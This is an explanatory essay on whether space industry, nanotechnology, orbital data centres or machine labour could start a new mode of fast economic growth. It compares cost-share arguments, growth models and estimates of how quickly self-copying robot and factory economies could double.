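A delay of eight months matters little in today's economy, where people already wait longer for some ships and aircraft. If the economy doubled every month, the same delay would rule out almost any investment when the money could be put to good use closer to home. Delay would be a much smaller problem for investments on the Moon, and a satellite can reach Earth orbit in minutes.

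The penalty is greatest for goods that must be shipped repeatedly. A self-copying factory would have to travel to the asteroids only once, and new designs could follow by radio. If it then doubled as fast as industry on Earth, it would stay eight doublings behind until growth on Earth slowed, and could then overtake Earth in less than a year. A monthly doubling time would therefore make distant places unattractive at first, but suddenly valuable once Earth was full. Metzger and colleagues want to move industry to the asteroids as early as possible because the Moon has limited ice, but they were considering much slower growth.

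### Data centres in orbit

Computing suits space better than most industries because its product is information, which reaches the ground almost instantly. It also needs a lot of electricity, and satellites in some orbits above the line between day and night have sunlight almost all the time.

Companies had announced very large plans by December 2026. On November 25, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centres (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). Nvidia then unveiled a computer for SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). The two companies had adapted one of Nvidia's existing AI systems to work in space (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026).

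Google booked a Blue Origin rocket for its Project Suncatcher (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026). Investors valued the start-up Starcloud at $2.3 billion, more than twice its valuation five months earlier (Jewett, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*, 2026). As of April 2026, however, companies had tested orbital data centres only on a small scale (*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, 2026).

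One attraction of putting data centres in orbit is that they would avoid the wait for power on the ground. In parts of Britain and North America, a new data centre may need 5 to 15 years to secure power, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). A few servers could reach orbit sooner, but they would not replace a giant data centre.

Cooling is harder in orbit than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists this among the limits that better maintenance can't remove. Even a perfect radiator at 60°C gives off only about 700 watts per square metre. A one-megawatt data centre would need at least 1,400 square metres of radiating surface, and a gigawatt one about 1.4 square kilometres. A hotter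 radiator could be smaller, but its temperature is limited by how much heat the chips can tolerate.

Cost is the larger uncertainty. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such satellites are technically feasible, but that they could compete with data centres on the ground for general computing only if they were light, long-lived, heavily used and very cheap to build and launch. Its figures imply a mass of about 40 kg per kilowatt of computing.

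Launch prices are a major obstacle to orbital computing. Metzger and colleagues put the typical price of reaching low orbit around 2010 at $10,000 per kilogram, and reported that SpaceX expected $1,500 to $2,400 with its Falcon Heavy rocket. Even at $1,500, launching 40 kg costs $60,000. Supplying one kilowatt on the ground for five years costs about $3,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. To break even on electricity alone, launches would have to cost less than $90 per kilogram. Orbital computing could still be worthwhile at a higher price if it saved a company years of waiting for a grid connection.

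Lighter satellites would also help. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* proposes a single panel that holds the solar cells and chips and radiates their heat. At 10 kg per kilowatt, launching each kilowatt would cost $15,000, still more than four times the five-year electricity bill.

Lunar manufacturing was much further behind. Metzger's team and its partners had tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010, but the Moon still had no factory in 2026. Earlier schedules had been far too optimistic. For example, Freitas and Merkle describe a Japanese proposal from the 1990s for robots to build a lunar station by 2024.

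Orbital data centres could become a large industry without anything like O'Neill's self-copying plant. But the satellites couldn't build more satellites, however many were in orbit, so their number could grow only as fast as industry on Earth could make and launch them.

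## Which costs each technology would remove, and what would still limit growth

Even if a lunar industry supplied Earth with free electricity, wages, rents and most other costs would stay about the same. For this reason, Hanson doubts that space industry could start a new growth mode, and he doubts nanotechnology for a similar reason. He judges each technology by how much people now spend on what it would make cheap. Designed software and brain emulation do best because they would make labour cheap, and labour is the largest cost in the economy. Some economists think even cheap labour might not be enough, since output also depends on whatever stays scarce.

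### What people spend money on

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity in rich countries. He put manufacturing at less than 10% of US output and argued that nanotechnology would make only the equipment manufacturers use cheaper. Wages made up about two thirds of income, and he thought labour's true share was higher because company profits often reward the earlier work of entrepreneurs.

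Hanson (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, a mailing list message, estimated what free manufacturing equipment would be worth. Manufacturing was then about 17% of the US economy, and physical capital of all kinds earned perhaps 20% of income. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5% of income, or roughly one year's economic growth. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, used the price of consumer goods instead. Manufacturing made up about 15% of that price and equipment about a third of the manufacturing cost, so equipment accounted for about 5% of the price.

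Energy is also a small share of output. In the same online discussion, Clemmensen (2003) suggested that better ways of generating and saving energy would matter more than medical nanotechnology, and quoted Hanson's reply that energy was only 1% to 2% of US output. Lorrey (2003) multiplied US electricity use by a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and estimated electricity's share at just under 3%.

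Labour's share of income has fallen since Hanson wrote. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts capital's share in US private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, so labour's share fell from 67% to 58%. Hanson's two thirds is somewhat high for American business, but labour is still by far the largest cost on his list. His other figures are more than fifteen years old and describe rich countries, and manufacturing is a larger part of economies such as China's. Even at 17%, though, manufacturing would be only about a quarter of labour's two thirds, and much of that 17% is wages.

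### How much one abundant input can add

Cost shares matter because they determine how much output rises when one input becomes plentiful. In the simplest case, each input's share of spending stays the same however cheap it gets. If an input has a share s and its quantity rises by a factor of x, output rises by a factor of

x^s

A hundredfold increase in an input with a 10% share therefore raises output by 58%. With a 67% share, output rises 22-fold.

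Constant shares are a generous assumption, because they require people to keep finding good uses for the cheap input. Economists measure how easily one input can take the place of others by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, shares stay constant. At 0.5, a 1% fall in an input's relative price raises its use, relative to other inputs, by only 0.5%, so people spend a smaller share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti derive the gain from an unlimited amount of one input when the elasticity σ is below 1:

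gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this works like a journey in which one stretch now takes no time but the rest takes as long as before. If that stretch used to take a tenth of the time, the whole trip takes 90% as long and the average speed rises by 11%. If it used to take two thirds of the time, the average speed triples.

| Input that becomes abundant | Share of spending | Hundredfold increase, constant shares | Unlimited amount, elasticity 0.5 | Unlimited amount, elasticity 0.3 |
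|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3% | +15% | +3% | +1% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 3.5% | +17% | +4% | +2% |
| All inputs to manufacturing | 10% | +58% | +11% | +5% |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 4.6-fold | +50% | +19% |
| All labour | 67% | 22-fold | 3-fold | +61% |

Labour is far ahead in every column, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average for capital and labour in one review of many studies. More recent studies they cite estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. Spending on computers also suggests a figure below 1, since computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as they became more powerful. But these estimates all come from an economy in which machines couldn't do most jobs, and may be a poor guide to one in which they can.

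### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

Each gain in the table would let the economy reach later levels of wealth sooner, as electricity did, but would not start a new growth mode. If output doubles every 15 years, a 58% rise equals about ten years of growth and a 22-fold rise about 67 years.

A lasting rise in the growth rate requires investment to produce more of the inputs that are now scarce, above all workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how much this matters in a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. If machines do a share α of the work and technology improves at a rate g, output per person grows at

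g / (1 − α)

If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the work, 3% when they do two thirds and 10% when they do nine tenths. Growth is faster because more of the economy's inputs can grow along with it. If machines do everything, the formula behind these figures no longer gives a steady rate, and growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines.

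This suggests a second reason to doubt that nanotechnology could start a new growth mode, besides the small share of costs it would reduce. It would make equipment cheaper, but investment can already produce equipment.

Aghion and colleagues point out that Zeira's formula doesn't fit the historical record. Automation has spread for two centuries, so under the formula growth and capital's share of income should both have kept rising, but both were fairly stable in the twentieth century. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, while their model uses a lower value.

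### Hanson's economy with machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the same idea into numbers in the late 1990s. Output is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Here A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour's exponent is well below two thirds because K includes education and training. Technology improves by 1% a year and population grows by 1.5%. The price of computers halves every two years, a continuously compounded fall of about 35% a year.

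Before machines can replace workers, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

so output doubles every 16 years. The top line adds up the outside sources of growth. Dividing by 0.48 allows for extra output paying for more capital and computers, which raise output again.

Eventually a computer able to do a person's job costs less than the person's wages are worth. L then includes machine workers, which investors can add as fast as they like and which get cheaper as quickly as other computers do. Labour's 0.25 joins the 0.02 for computers:

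(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Output now doubles every 18 months. Because 45% is a continuous rate, output grows about 57% in a year. The formula makes Hanson's cost-share test precise. Falling computer prices used to add 0.7 percentage points to the formula's numerator, and now they add more than nine.

The result depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 1% divided by 0.23, which is 4.3% again. In this model, being able to build workers isn't enough for a new growth mode. Hanson deliberately chose exponents that add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model the exponents add up to 1, and growth can be fast without further progress. Raising Hanson's exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months. For output to double every month,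 their sum would have to be about 0.99.

Hanson also considers jobs that people want humans to do, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. If such jobs keep a 5% share, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18. That is a small slowdown in return for keeping some work human, but the 27-month figure depends on the share staying at 5% however rich everyone becomes.

In another version, technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Cutting the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then reduces the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth never settles to a steady rate. Because such a small change in the exponent changes the result so much, this version is weak evidence for any particular doubling time.

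Machines could take over jobs quickly even if they do so gradually. Suppose jobs are ranked by how large an advantage people have over computers, and that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Human wages rise while machines do only some jobs, but may fall as fast as computer prices once machines can do nearly all of them.

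Hanson defended such fast growth by citing his study of past growth modes, whose median forecast was that the economy would shift around 2025 to doubling every one or two years. That date has passed without the shift. The model also assumes that new equipment and workers are available immediately, which leaves out the time it takes to build machines.

### Replies for nanotechnology

Advocates of nanotechnology can fairly object that Hanson's figure of one year's growth allows for very few new uses of free equipment. The figure is almost exactly what an unlimited supply of equipment would add at an elasticity of 0.5. With constant shares, equipment a hundred times as plentiful would add 17% to output, and products that nobody can make today could add more.

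Phoenix (2003) argued that a new way of making things might cause equipment prices to fall faster. Technologies improve at different speeds, he wrote, and computers took off because transistors could improve in a way that vacuum tubes couldn't. He was replying to the idea that nanotechnology would only continue the slow, centuries-old trend towards more precise and automated manufacturing.

By Hanson's growth formula, if manufacturing equipment had an exponent of 0.035 and got cheaper as quickly as computers, growth would rise from 4.3% to 6.8% a year, and output would double about every ten years. For growth to reach 30%, the equipment's price would have to keep halving roughly every ten weeks. In Freitas's example, raw material accounts for most of the cost of a nanofactory's products, so prices couldn't fall that fast for long unless material got cheaper too.

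A broader reply is that nanotechnology would save much more than equipment. An early critic of Hanson's, in a message headed *SCI and ECON Nanatech*, imagined a landowner programming a nanosystem to build a saltwater pipeline that extends itself through the rock to the nearest ocean, without extra money or workers. Most of the saving is on construction work. Hanson agreed in 2000 that cheaper labour and skills in manufacturing would matter more than free equipment, and that cheaper labour in every industry would be "a huge deal".

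The landowner's machine passes the cost-share test because it replaces a construction crew. It would need software that could steer through unexpected rock and repair its own faults, so machine intelligence would deserve much of the credit. Hanson adds that fully automated production may cost much more to design. The landowner would also need permission from everyone whose land lay in the way.

The advocates have a better argument from history. Cotton spinning and steam engines accounted for only a small part of British spending in the 1760s, so anyone applying a cost-share test then would have dismissed both just before the economy began to change. Hanson could answer that neither invention started the industrial growth mode by itself. But today's cost shares can't show how people will spend money on goods that don't exist yet, so the test is better at ruling out a quick effect than a slow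 one.

### Replies for energy and space

Lorrey defended energy by arguing that it affects the cost of everything else, including medicine. That is true, but it doesn't increase energy's share, because his 3% already includes the electricity that hospitals buy. Adding part of medicine's cost would count that electricity twice. Including fuel for vehicles and heating would raise the figure, but it would still be far below labour's share.

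Cheap generation might not make electricity cheap. In his 1998 essay on whether a singularity was near, Hanson observed that most of what people pay for electricity covers delivery. Power from orbit would still have to reach homes and factories.

The case for energy is stronger as a later limit on growth than as a driver of it. Suppose energy accounts for 3% of spending, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 0.5, and every other input grows a hundredfold while the energy supply stays the same. Output then rises only 25-fold, and energy's share of spending climbs to about 76%. Even with unlimited amounts of every other input, output could rise no more than 33-fold. An input that would add very little to growth today could therefore become the main limit on it after another technology had started a new growth mode.

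The same reasoning applies to the room, sunlight and materials that space offers. In the 2004 essay that Finney circulated, Hanson dismissed space colonization as a driver of faster growth partly because people spend so little on land. They spend little because land isn't yet scarce enough to stop most kinds of production, but it soon would be if the economy doubled every month.

### Hanson's case against any single technology

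Hanson's 1998 essay gives a reason for doubt that goes beyond small cost shares. Hanson starts from the return that investors demand. People prefer to consume now, and those who expect to be richer later have even less reason to wait. In his model, the return they require is

r = 3% + g

where g is the growth of consumption per person. With g at 2%, investors want 5%. If consumption per person were to double every year, they would want more than 70%, even from the worst project they were still willing to fund.

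A new technology could make a moderate number of projects far more productive without changing the growth rate. Anyone can try to develop a new kind of car or operating system, so companies race to be first. They start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, although the project would pay much better if everyone waited, and the race uses up the extra profit.

To speed up growth, a technology would have to improve the worst project that investors fund anywhere in the world, so Hanson thought it would have to improve almost every form of capital. Computers fell short because they were getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them. He thought many technologies together might bring fast growth in about 150 years.

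Finney couldn't see how the essay fitted with Hanson's later forecast. The essay's model also suggests an explanation, which is that the two make different assumptions about population. The essay's argument about investors requires population to grow by less than about 3% a year. Machine workers break that condition, because investors can add them as fast as the economy needs them. Total output can then grow very quickly while consumption per worker falls, so investors needn't demand ever higher returns. Hanson hadn't simply changed his mind, since his model of machine workers dates from about the same time as the essay.

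This resolves only part of the conflict, because fast growth in total output still requires even the worst investment to be highly productive. Machine workers could do the training and reorganization that delayed the benefits of computers, but their low cost alone wouldn't shorten a planning dispute, and they couldn't create more land.

### Tasks that improve slowly

Economists sometimes call such bottlenecks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of excellent parts but broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed.

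Aghion and colleagues connect weak links to the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products get cheap. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, so growth comes to depend on work that is essential but hard to improve.

In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People end up doing almost none of the work, yet labour still earns about two thirds of income and growth settles at a steady 2%, because the few human tasks left are essential and expensive. This complicates Hanson's test, since automating most tasks may leave most of the spending on labour in place.

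Physical limits could also hold back growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can become. Even a superintelligent machine might not be able to overcome that limit. Even if software made some tasks infinitely productive, output would still depend on the others.

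In a study of how much weak links have mattered, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, the country would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. By that estimate, growth has come mainly from using machines for more kinds of work, which supports Hanson's 1998 view that a driver of faster growth must be very broad.

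But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. Under their main assumptions, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the evidence for their account of growth largely disappears.

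Their forecasts depend on how much AI differs from earlier machines. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back output, so the largest gains come late.

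Hanson's model and Jones and Tonetti's give very different growth rates when a few tasks stay human for ever. In Jones and Tonetti's example, people keep 5% of tasks and machines become infinitely good at the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Hanson's economy, with 5% of output going to human labour, doubles every 27 months. He assumes that human work keeps a constant share of spending, while in Jones and Tonetti's model that share eventually rises to almost 100%.

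The more likely outcome depends on which tasks remain. The examples Jones and Tonetti suggest are caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Factories could keep multiplying without kindergarten teachers or professional athletes, but not if every new building needed a human electrician. So industrial growth might depend on far fewer tasks than people's well-being does.

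The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar argument and predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work. It attributes nearly all of this gap to whether general-purpose robots arrive around 2030 or in the 2040s or later. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise traces the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

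The blog Bayesian Investor goes too far in saying that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. The same arithmetic would then apply to the next scarce input, which the blog expects to be mainly energy. Factories can make power stations and solar panels but not people, so growth would depend on how quickly they could make this equipment.

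## How fast each technology's equipment could copy itself

In an economy where machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly equipment can copy itself. Hanson forecasts that output will double every few weeks, but calculations based on today's factories give a doubling time of about a year, even when labour is almost free. The technologies differ in how much they could shorten the doubling time from a year towards a few weeks.

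### The AK model

Economists describe such an economy with the AK model. Output is

Y = A × K

where K is the stock of equipment, including any machines that replace workers, and A is how much each unit of equipment produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output in new equipment, and a fraction δ of the old equipment wears out each year, equipment and output both grow at

g = s × A − δ

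Suppose $100 of equipment produces $50 of output a year, and $5 of the equipment wears out each year. Investing a fifth of the output makes the stock of equipment grow by 5% a year, and investing all of it gives 45%. In today's economy, output per dollar of equipment would fall as equipment was added, because there wouldn't be enough people to use it.

Hanson bases his forecast on this model in the Overcoming Bias post about labour from factories. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that producing new workers takes much longer. If machines could replace almost all workers, he thinks output could plausibly double every month or so.

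For output to double monthly, g must be about 8.3 a year. Even if people reinvested all output, each dollar of equipment would have to produce more than eight dollars' worth of new equipment annually. The figures that Davidson and Hadshar use for American manufacturing imply about 48 cents. Hanson's post doesn't explain where "weeks to months" comes from. A single car plant may well ship cars worth as much as its own machinery within months, but much of the cars' value comes from steel, parts and electricity that other equipment produced.

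The model also produces steady growth only if output rises exactly in proportion to equipment. If returns are lower, growth slows over time, and if they are higher, it accelerates. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls this a "knife edge". This is a good reason to distrust the model over centuries, but it matters less over a short era such as Hanson's em era, which he expects to last just a year or two. If each doubling of equipment raised output by only 93%, growth after ten doublings would still be about 70% as fast as at the start.

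Wear can matter more. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) compares the rate at which robots build robots with the rate at which owners retire them. If each robot builds a tenth of a robot a year and lasts five years, it replaces only half of itself, and the robot population shrinks unless people keep adding to it. Robots might become more productive as their numbers grow, however. With N robots, the number of replacements per robot is then

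(r / δ) × e^(kN)

where r is how many robots each one builds per year at first, δ is the fraction retired each year, and k measures how much numbers help. With r/δ at one half, the population starts to sustain itself once N exceeds 0.69/k. Until then, factories full of robots would still depend on people.

### Why software would come before robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up software first and physical production later. The mental tasks in a field such as AI research are less varied than the world's physical tasks. They also produce documents and screen recordings that developers can use to train AI, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

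The physical stage would also move more slowly at first. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

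In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. A labourer might wear a phone with a camera and microphone and get advice on each task, while software coordinates the whole site. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual work would contribute a factor of two, better-run firms a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of two.

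That looks optimistic. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses official data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between plants, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Even a tenfold gain would equal about 50 years of growth at today's 15-year doubling time, after which growth would slow again.

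Robot factories come next. They could make parts for each other's machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself, as long as the factories together could make everything they contained. Many of the robots might look human at first, because most existing equipment is built for people. Once these factories could not get any faster, engineers would make the machines smaller, which would eventually lead to nanotechnology.

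There could be a long wait between software that does mental work and robots that do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which computers take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The 80-year gap follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work and that the supply of computing grows by 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years.

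Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects almost no gap between AI that can do every remote job and robots that can do skilled physical work. He argues that such AI would need the spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots lack today. The machinery has been strong and precise enough for decades, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. This is evidence that a machine with a competent operator can do skilled physical work, but not that software will soon be competent enough. Binder says that current systems are not close to doing everything people can do.

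### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies, with physical technology otherwise unchanged. They call their note rough and have limited confidence in its methods. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce capital worth as much as its own. Davidson and Hadshar, who make this estimate, print both figures in billions but must mean trillions. Investment in manufacturing buildings and other structures alone was $124 billion that year (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Private fixed investment*, 2026), far more than a total capital stock of $5.4 billion. The Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*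 (2025) puts the fixed assets of all private business, excluding housing, at $33.7 trillion in 2022. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be 16% of that, which is believable, though neither series gives the manufacturing total directly.

Two years is slightly too long even on these numbers, because new equipment would start producing before the first set had finished copying itself. With A at 0.48 in the AK formula, the stock of equipment would double in about 1.8 years if manufacturers reinvested everything and a tenth of the equipment wore out each year. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that AI management makes the equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. They leave out the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, because they think factories running day and night would more than make up for it.

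Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from one humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price assumes existing factories whose cost is spread over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, new factories would have to earn back their cost ten times as fast. Building them in weeks would also cost much more than building them in a year or two. They therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would do the mental work that now makes up much of a robot's cost.

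Their main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but the appendix with the derivation gives "a few years".

Robots in 2026 are also much less productive than the estimate assumes. The Chinese company UBTech says its Walker S2 humanoid is 30% to 50% as productive as a human, according to Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results*. If that is the rate per hour, a $100,000 robot working around the clock would take 20 to 33 months to earn back its price. Better software could raise its output without changing the machine, so today's productivity is better evidence of when fast copying could begin than of how fast it could eventually become.

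*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts the payback time of a $100,000 robot at under six months. It adds that robots could multiply faster than their own earnings allow, because a 200% annual return would attract outside investment. This investment could pay for the first few million robots. Once robots were a large part of the economy, though, growth in the number of robots would depend on how much steel, machinery and electricity was available.

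### Copying a whole supply chain

Binder calculates how fast all of these could grow together. He starts with US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds the equipment each industry owns, how quickly it wears out, and the robots and computers that would replace its workers. He then finds the highest growth rate that all the industries could share if they reinvested all their output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

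*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an economy that doubles in about ten and a half months with existing production methods and round-the-clock operation. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy lengthens this to 14 months. The doubling time would be nine months if every plant ran without pause. In that series, a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks, but the economy that makes such robots takes several times longer to double.

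Cheaper robots would do little to shorten the doubling time, because most of it goes into making the rest of the equipment. Even if robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise only from ten and a half months to about 18. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%.

Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it couldn't switch to making more equipment all at once. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses electricity and other utilities as a rough measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. If people invested half of output and new equipment took six months to start working, the paper estimates that utilities would take 4.3 years to double the first time and another 2.3 years to double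 again.

Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because goods that machines made in enormous quantities would become very cheap. Steel and electricity production could therefore double every year for a while without world GDP growing as fast.

### Delays, chips and customers

Construction time is a greater obstacle to monthly doubling than to yearly doubling. If equipment takes τ years to start working after the economy has made its parts, then with everything reinvested and no wear,

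g = A × e^(−g × τ)

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Because builders install materials throughout the project, the average part is in place for about half that time, or three months, before the factory is finished. An economy that doubled every month would grow eightfold during that delay. To sustain that growth, each dollar of equipment would have to produce about $67 a year, instead of the $8.30 needed with no delay. If the economy doubled every year instead, the same delay would raise the required output by only 19%.

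Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that cameras, bearings and batteries for robots are plentiful, but the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb are not. If all the suitable gears in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 a year, some 30 times as many as in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in Western countries. If demand surges at the end of 2027 and people still run the factories, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

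They also collected examples of wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year at its fastest during the Second World War, doubling every eight months. Synthetic rubber grew even faster, doubling in a little over five months, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. These industries could take workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole can't do. The examples suggest that a doubling time of months is realistic for one favoured industry, but they give little support for a doubling time of weeks.

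Advanced chips could be harder to scale up than gears. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip plants are so complex and slow to build that they might limit growth by about the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy would need, so investors could build extra plants early to allow for the delay, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the industry in detail. His tables show how much a chip plant costs and what it buys, but not whether spending enough money could quickly double the supply of machines that only a few companies know how to make.

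Metals matter less in his calculations. Even if copper mines needed two or three times as much equipment per ton, growth would barely slow. Oil is scarcer, and building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to about 18. That figure is based on only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this was too little.

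Another reader asked who would buy everything if the economy doubled every month. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that owners who spent all their income on more equipment would see their profits collapse and end up with the equivalent of empty cities. Binder answers that an economy investing only half its output would still double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods to consumers. He adds, much as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Later growth might depend on projects with almost no natural limit, such as an arms race.

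Binder also plays down the jobs that machines can't do. He argues that if people had to do only one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes almost anyone could learn the remaining task. Even then, twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, so machines would soon have to do the last task too.

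A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder accepted that the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible, but thought they were very little help in judging how likely it is. Binder does assume the hardest step, since his economy begins with machines that can already do all the work.

### From a year to a few weeks

Better use of cheap labour could shorten the doubling time without any new inventions. Factories have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so they need more equipment for each ton of output. If robots cost little, a steel mill run as it was in 1947, with many workers and fewer machines, might be the better investment. Companies could also do without offices and build equipment to last a few years instead of thirty. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that changes like these would cut the doubling time to between four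 and eight months. He thinks existing methods can't go much faster.

Smaller equipment might copy itself faster. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a simplified machine shop that makes its own tools. The engineer who proposed it explained in a comment on Binder's series that a full-size shop with human staff would copy itself in about a year. Running day and night with shorter-lived equipment would shorten this, but the largest gain would come from shrinking everything to a fifth of its size, which would bring the doubling time down to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up when shrunk, and at some point the tiny machines would have to build full-size ones. Still, the miniature shop is an intermediate step between ordinary factories and nanotechnology, and it needs no new chemistry.

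Davidson and Hadshar instead rely on the fact that costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience. Halving costs takes about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, between one and ten in chemicals, and only 0.2 in computer chips. They assume that robot numbers would double one to five times before robots cost half as much to make, and that robots would then multiply twice as fast.

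Such learning would greatly speed up growth. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves with every three doublings, the number of robots would be doubling every month after about four years, when there would be 1,700 times as many as at the start. If each halving takes five doublings instead, robots would reach that rate after six and a half years, when there would be about 250,000 times as many.

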